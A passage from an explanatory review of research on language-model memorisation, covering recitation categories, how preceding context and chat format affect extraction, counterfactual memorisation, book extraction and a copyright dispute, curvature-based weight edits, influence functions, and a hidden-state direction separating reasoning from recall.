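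They scored each set of categories by its F1 score, which combines how many of a category's passages the networks find and how many of their labels for it are right. They used the score of the worst category in each set. The three categories of Prashanth and colleagues, plus one for passages the model hadn't memorised, scored 64.7%. The best of the 54 sets tested scored 89.0% and had only three categories:

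- **Guess:** the passage follows a simple pattern, or its opening largely determines the continuation, for example through repeated wording.
- **Recall:** the model reproduces the passage, but it doesn't meet the conditions for a guess.
- **Non-memorised:** the model doesn't continue the passage exactly.

Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but the new categories still do much better on a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, scoring 84% compared with 53% for the old ones. Most of the improvement comes from merging the categories for frequent and rare passages, which gave 87.7% even with the original definition of a pattern.

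The networks identified guesses mainly from the lower layers, where attention linked repeated parts of the text. They identified recall mainly from the upper layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorising a passage after only a few exposures may be an illusion. Their results don't settle this, because a model could store a passage after two copies and still use the same attention patterns for it as for one it has seen a thousand times. They also didn't examine the MLP layers or the directions in the weights that recitation uses, or test whether changing the attention patterns would stop recitation.

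### What comes before the opening

In ordinary use, the opening of a passage often follows other text, such as a document a search tool has added to the prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects recitation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Each model received the openings of about 49,400 random passages of web text, with each opening given alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. The documents came from Wikipedia, a collection of biomedical abstracts and a question-and-answer site.

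The researchers calculated the probability of the exact 32-token continuation instead of generating text. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was above about 1 in 9 million, equivalent to 61% for each token. A passage could therefore count even if the model would rarely produce it.

The table shows the number of extractable passages. A passage is stable if it is extractable in all three conditions. The last column shows stable passages as a share of those extractable in at least one condition. This share is a range because it is calculated from the overlaps between pairs of conditions.

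| Model | Tokens in opening | Opening alone | After related document | After unrelated document | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32 | 116 | 95 | 106 | 58–60% |
| OLMo | 32 | 87 | 74 | 80 | 51–55% |
| Falcon | 32 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 63–66% |
| Llama | 128 | 659 | 672 | 665 | 89% |
| OLMo | 128 | 582 | 592 | 580 | 87% |
| Falcon | 128 | 571 | 567 | 568 | 94% |

The length of the opening mattered far more than the text before it. With the opening alone, the extraction rate rose from 0.09–0.23% at 32 tokens to 1.2–1.3% at 128. Between a third and a half of the extractable passages depended on the preceding text when the opening was short, but only 6–13% did when it was long. Nearly all of these were already close to the threshold.

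Satvaty and colleagues conclude that preceding text suppresses recitation more often than it enables it. This holds for short openings in Llama and OLMo, but with long openings, a related document slightly increased the number of extractable passages in both models.

Earlier text could greatly change the probability of reciting an individual passage. Given the first lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama gave the exact continuation a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion. This rose to about 1 in 6,700 when a discussion of words for someone who loves silence came before those lines. In Falcon, the probability of a standard notice from the Yellow Pages website fell from about 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 77 billion after a question about software for hosting a project.

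Some of the extractable passages probably weren't memorised. In one example, a forum post repeats itself, so the opening contains the whole continuation and the model only has to copy it. Meta also hasn't published Llama 3's training data, so some passages may never have been in it.

The chat format had a larger effect than any document. When the researchers put a passage's opening in a user's message, so that the model's reply had to begin with the continuation, all three models had far fewer extractable passages. The model was no longer continuing the text as it had appeared in training. Jang and colleagues similarly found that a small change just before the answer could stop a model from recalling a fact.

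### Comparing with a model that never saw the passage

A counterfactual test for memorisation compares two copies of a model, one trained with a passage and one without it. The passage counts as memorised only if the first copy predicts it better, which excludes passages that are merely predictable.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* gives the example of a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can already predict many of the words, and so relies less on memory to recite it.

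The study also proposes a stricter version, called contextual memorisation. Suppose that, partway through training, the loss on a passage is 2.3 for the copy trained with it and 2.6 for the copy trained without it. The passage already counts as memorised by the counterfactual standard. But if the second copy later reaches a loss of 2.0 just by learning from other text, the first copy hadn't yet done better than general learning allows. The stricter standard therefore compares the first copy with the second copy's best result at any stage:

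score = (best loss without the passage − loss with it) / best loss without the passage

If the first copy eventually reaches a loss of 0.5, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75.

Changing the standard for memorisation can reverse the order in which strings count as memorised. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and followed three that appeared with different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2, the most frequent string took 6 passes through the data and the others took 10 and 12. Under both the counterfactual and the contextual standard, the order was reversed. Frequent strings had more structure in common with the rest of the language, so a model could predict them well without being trained on them. The order depended on the language, though, and the researchers found an exception.

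Retraining a large model without each passage would be too expensive, so for real text the researchers substituted a different model. They took 10,000 passages that Pythia-1B had reproduced in a prefix test and gave them to OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset. OLMo reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia on 39%. The researchers conclude that such passages are predictable rather than specifically memorised.

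This is convincing for passages such as a list of consecutive dates, but less convincing for others that OLMo also reproduced almost perfectly, such as a Bible passage and the notice for a common software licence. General knowledge of English isn't enough to predict their exact wording, so OLMo had probably seen them in its own training data. The comparison therefore probably overstates how many passages a model could predict without having seen them.

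*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a check that needs fewer resources. It sets the threshold for memorisation using text that wasn't in the training data, and counts a passage as memorised only if its probability is higher than that threshold.

### Whole books, and a dispute over short matches

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Gemini 2.5 Pro to recite 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 to recite 70.3%. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, yielded 10% or less.

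*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that modified versions of three large models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. The method counts any match of five or more consecutive words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model could easily produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having memorised the book. The method also pools matches from generated text about 100 times as long as the book, which makes chance matches more likely.

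Cooper adds that the prompts may have revealed some of the wording, and that the study had no control experiments to show how many matches were false positives. But Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine recitation, and thinks it very plausible that large models have memorised much more copyrighted text than researchers have found.

The dispute also matters for copyright law, and Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper as evidence. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes the paper's argument that recited text could substitute for the original, for example by letting readers avoid a paywall. Cooper replies that this is a separate question from whether a model has stored a text or can reproduce it. Even a long exact match shows only that the model has memorised that part of a book,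 not that the output could replace the whole book.

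## Whether recitation, factual recall and reasoning use different weights

A prefix test shows that a model can recite a passage, but not which weights it uses. If recitation, factual recall and reasoning depended on different weights, removing the weights used for one should harm that ability and spare the others. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They divided its weight matrices according to a property called loss curvature.

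### Steep for one text, flat on average

Small changes to a trained model's weights can raise its loss steeply or barely at all, depending on the direction of the change. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises in a given direction.

Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the right weights can stop the model from reciting an exact sequence. Merullo and colleagues point out that directions used for memorisation have low curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose a sample has 10,000 texts, and one direction matters only for reciting one of them. If its curvature is 100 for that text and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.01. Another direction that helps with the grammar of every text, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1, which is 100 times higher.

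Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, write the average as:

F = (1/N) Σₓ Fₓ

Here N is the number of examples, and Fₓ measures how sensitive the model's output for example x is to each change in the weights. Sensitivity accumulates along directions that many examples share, while sensitivity along a direction that serves a single example shrinks by a factor of about N.

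### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix

The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large for a language model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two smaller matrices for each weight matrix W. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and calculated:

A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ

The vector a is the input to W, and g is the gradient at W's output, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each output number. So A describes which input patterns are common and strong, and G describes which output changes affect the loss most. The method can be used without knowing which texts the model has memorised.

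Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pair forms a component of W, uᵢvⱼᵀ, that responds to the input pattern vⱼ and adds uᵢ to the output. This component has the same form as a key-value pair in an associative memory, though it may not correspond to exactly one fact. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, and its strength in W is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

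The edit ranks the pairs by λᵢμⱼ, keeps the highest until their products add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the others. For example, if the λ values are 9 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps that pair and removes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues used a 60% threshold on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. They chose these settings by testing which ones suppressed a set of known memorised passages.

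### What the edit damages

Even before the edit, memorised and ordinary text activated the directions differently. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the bottom half of the ranked directions was 23.1% more active on memorised text, and the top tenth was 26% more active on ordinary text. The differences are moderate, so both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the ranking.

The edit had a much larger effect on recitation. The researchers collected passages whose next 48 tokens the model could reproduce exactly from the first 64, and historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. The table compares scores before and after the edit:

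| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the source article in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
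| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% | 93% |
| True-or-false logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Factual recall therefore fell between recitation and logical reasoning, but the effect varied widely between facts. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' CEOs dropped by 78% of its original level. CEOs were also among the facts that Hernandez and colleagues' linear formula could rarely extract. Merullo and colleagues suggest that frequent facts are better preserved, as would be expected from averaging over many texts. However, they ordered the relations by how readily another model had learned a linear structure for them, which is only a rough guide to frequency.

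The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8. This general harm doesn't explain the losses on facts and arithmetic, because another method raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, while the model kept 98% of its TriviaQA score and 90% of its GSM8K score. That method, BalancedSubnet, learns which MLP weights to switch off to suppress a chosen set of passages. It cut recitation of training passages to 6.0%, but was much less effective on the quotations, which it hadn't trained on, leaving 60% of them intact.

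The recitation scores alone are weaker evidence that curvature matters. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular values of the weight matrices and ignored curvature, cut recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations. The curvature edit also did not fully erase the passages. When the researchers varied where the prompt began or ended, the longest exact matches roughly doubled, from an average of 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Reciting some of the passages may not require much memorisation either, since the set includes a rising list of numbers, which Dentan and colleagues would class as a guess.

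### Why damage doesn't prove memorisation

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model worked out 80 and 160 and gave the right total of 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps but gave the total as 220.

The edit might have removed sums that the model had memorised. Or the model might have a general procedure for addition that depends on directions it rarely uses. If only one text in 10,000 requires addition, a direction used to add any two numbers correctly can have the same low average curvature as one used to recite a single passage. Merullo and colleagues accept that they can't tell these explanations apart. Their results show that arithmetic relies on narrowly used directions, but not that the model has memorised the answers.

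Bernstein and colleagues found a similar problem in a simple linear model that they could analyse exactly. Its inputs contained useful features and random ones, and some of its training labels were wrong. When a useful feature was too weak, its direction became mixed with the directions that fitted the wrong labels, so removing low-curvature directions erased useful information as well as memorised errors.

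The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. One wrong digit makes an arithmetic answer wrong, whereas a model can answer a true-or-false question correctly by guessing. The edit changes only MLP layers, so it may not harm tasks that rely on attention to copy information from the prompt, such as TriviaQA with the article supplied. If the model still recalls a fact after the edit, it may be using the backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found.

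The link with memorisation is clearer in image classifiers, because researchers can force a model to memorise by giving images random labels. Merullo and colleagues did this with 10% of a model's training images. After their edit, the model gave the random label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. The model could therefore often classify an image correctly once it no longer recalled the random label.

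But the separation can depend on the layer. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small image classifier on real photographs and 500 images of random noise, then kept only the highest-curvature directions in one layer at a time. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, the model classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, this method couldn't separate the two kinds of image.

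The researchers trained another model with 10% wrong labels. One of its late layers separated true labels from false ones well when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but less well when they used the whole training set. The ranking of directions therefore depends on the data used to measure curvature. For OLMo-2, measuring curvature on a sample with more arithmetic might move the directions for addition up the ranking, which would protect them from the edit.

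### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at training data instead of weights. They wanted to know which documents had made a model's answers more likely. Retraining the model without each of millions of documents is impossible, so they used an influence function, which estimates from the finished model how removing a document would change the answer's probability. Leaving out scaling factors, the formula is:

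influence = (gradient for the answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient for the document)

Each gradient lists how small changes to the weights would change the loss on that text. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the document also makes the answer more likely, so the influence is positive. H is the curvature matrix, which Ruis and colleagues estimated with a refined version of K-FAC. Its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, because a single document can move the weights further where doing so barely changes the loss on the other training data.

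"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on the answers of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic and the slope between two points, while the larger model's covered slopes and linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered the whole written solution.

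For reasoning questions of the same type but with different numbers, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the others. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. It was also absent for most control questions that looked like the reasoning ones but required no reasoning. Similar wording therefore doesn't explain the result, although the layout of the steps may explain some of it.

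The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer:

| Questions | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning: answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared in the sample, but not in the most influential documents. For the slope questions, the influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or a computer program. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

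Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The researchers conclude that reasoning draws on a broader set of documents. However, in the larger model the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which suggests the opposite. The researchers suggest that a model may have to be trained on a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents.

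The sample covers only part of the training data, so the rest might include documents that contain the worked answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, since the documents they found were clearly relevant and the models only had to do simple calculations.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

A document can be influential without containing the fact itself. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the relevant sentences. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that named both Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one if that name was uncommon.

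They then studied facts that a model learned only when the training data included sentences naming both of the fact's entities. If influence functions find the source of a fact, most of the sentences they rank highest should be of this kind. But at best, 35% of the ten most influential sentences named both entities. With K-FAC on the models trained on Wikipedia, 19% named both and 66% named only one.

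A sentence that mentions only Warsaw may still make "Warsaw" a more likely answer in general. The models may also answer some questions without any sentence that states the fact. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts tested and lost only 261 of them when the researchers removed the relevant sentences. But the search for names may have missed some mentions, and because the questions were multiple-choice, a model could sometimes succeed by ruling out other options.

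These models were much smaller than those Ruis and colleagues studied, and the method worked better for some grammatical patterns than for facts. The results make it less certain that a factual answer comes mainly from documents that state it, but they don't undermine the contrast between facts and reasoning.

### A direction for reasoning and recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines hidden states instead. The researchers calculated a direction much as Lou and colleagues did, by subtracting the average state for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions. They used the state at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer.

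Hong and colleagues sorted the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, by having GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each one needed. They counted GSM8K as reasoning and PopQA as memory.

This direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. In Llama 3 8B, an MMLU-Pro question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of the question. In Mistral 7B, the correlation was 0.75. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

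The researchers then pushed the hidden states towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for memory questions. In Llama, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions and from 41.1% to 48.3% on the memory questions. Gains on the other datasets were usually smaller, such as 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on PopQA across the four models. The researchers tuned the strength of the push on separate questions and chose its direction by question type, so using the method requires knowing in advance which ability a question needs.

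Hong and colleagues also used the direction to look for memorised answers to GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic keeps the structure of 100 GSM8K problems but changes details such as the numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on these variants than on the original problems. They infer that the models had partly memorised GSM8K. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether the problems were in the training data.

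Further training may change the direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a third-party version trained on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones of similar length. In each version, a direction calculated from that version's own hidden states ranked every reasoning question above every factual one at the best layers. But the cosine similarity between the two versions' directions averaged only 0.45 across layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

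Two unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so the model had kept part of the original direction. Even within the untrained version, two ways of calculating the direction gave results with an average similarity of only 0.85. Nabi didn't test whether steering with the old direction would still work after training.

The direction might track the topic of a question as well as the need for reasoning. A simple classifier that used only the words in each question sorted 96% of Nabi's questions correctly. Hong and colleagues' steering results are better evidence that the direction affects how a model answers, but Nabi's study included no steering.

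### Why the methods disagree about arithmetic

All three approaches find a difference between factual recall and at least some kinds of reasoning. They place arithmetic on different sides:

| Study | What it examines | Where arithmetic falls |
|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Weights whose removal harms an answer | With factual recall |
| Ruis and colleagues | Documents that make a written solution more likely | With procedures |
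| Hong and colleagues | Hidden states at the end of a question | With reasoning |

These results can all be true. In the sheep problem, the edited model still selected the right quantities and failed only at adding them. Hong and colleagues measure the hidden state before the model has calculated anything, when it may already represent the kind of problem. Ruis and colleagues score the whole solution, most of which describes the method. Merullo and colleagues use the GSM8K score, which depends on the final number, so one failed calculation counts as a wrong answer.

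A model could learn addition from thousands of documents that demonstrate it and still store the procedure in weights that most text never uses. The number of texts that need a skill directly affects average curvature, while the number of documents that teach it does not.

The studies also test different kinds of reasoning. The tasks that best survived the curvature edit were mostly logic puzzles without numbers, while Ruis and colleagues tested only mathematics. It is therefore unknown whether logic puzzles also depend on documents that demonstrate a procedure.
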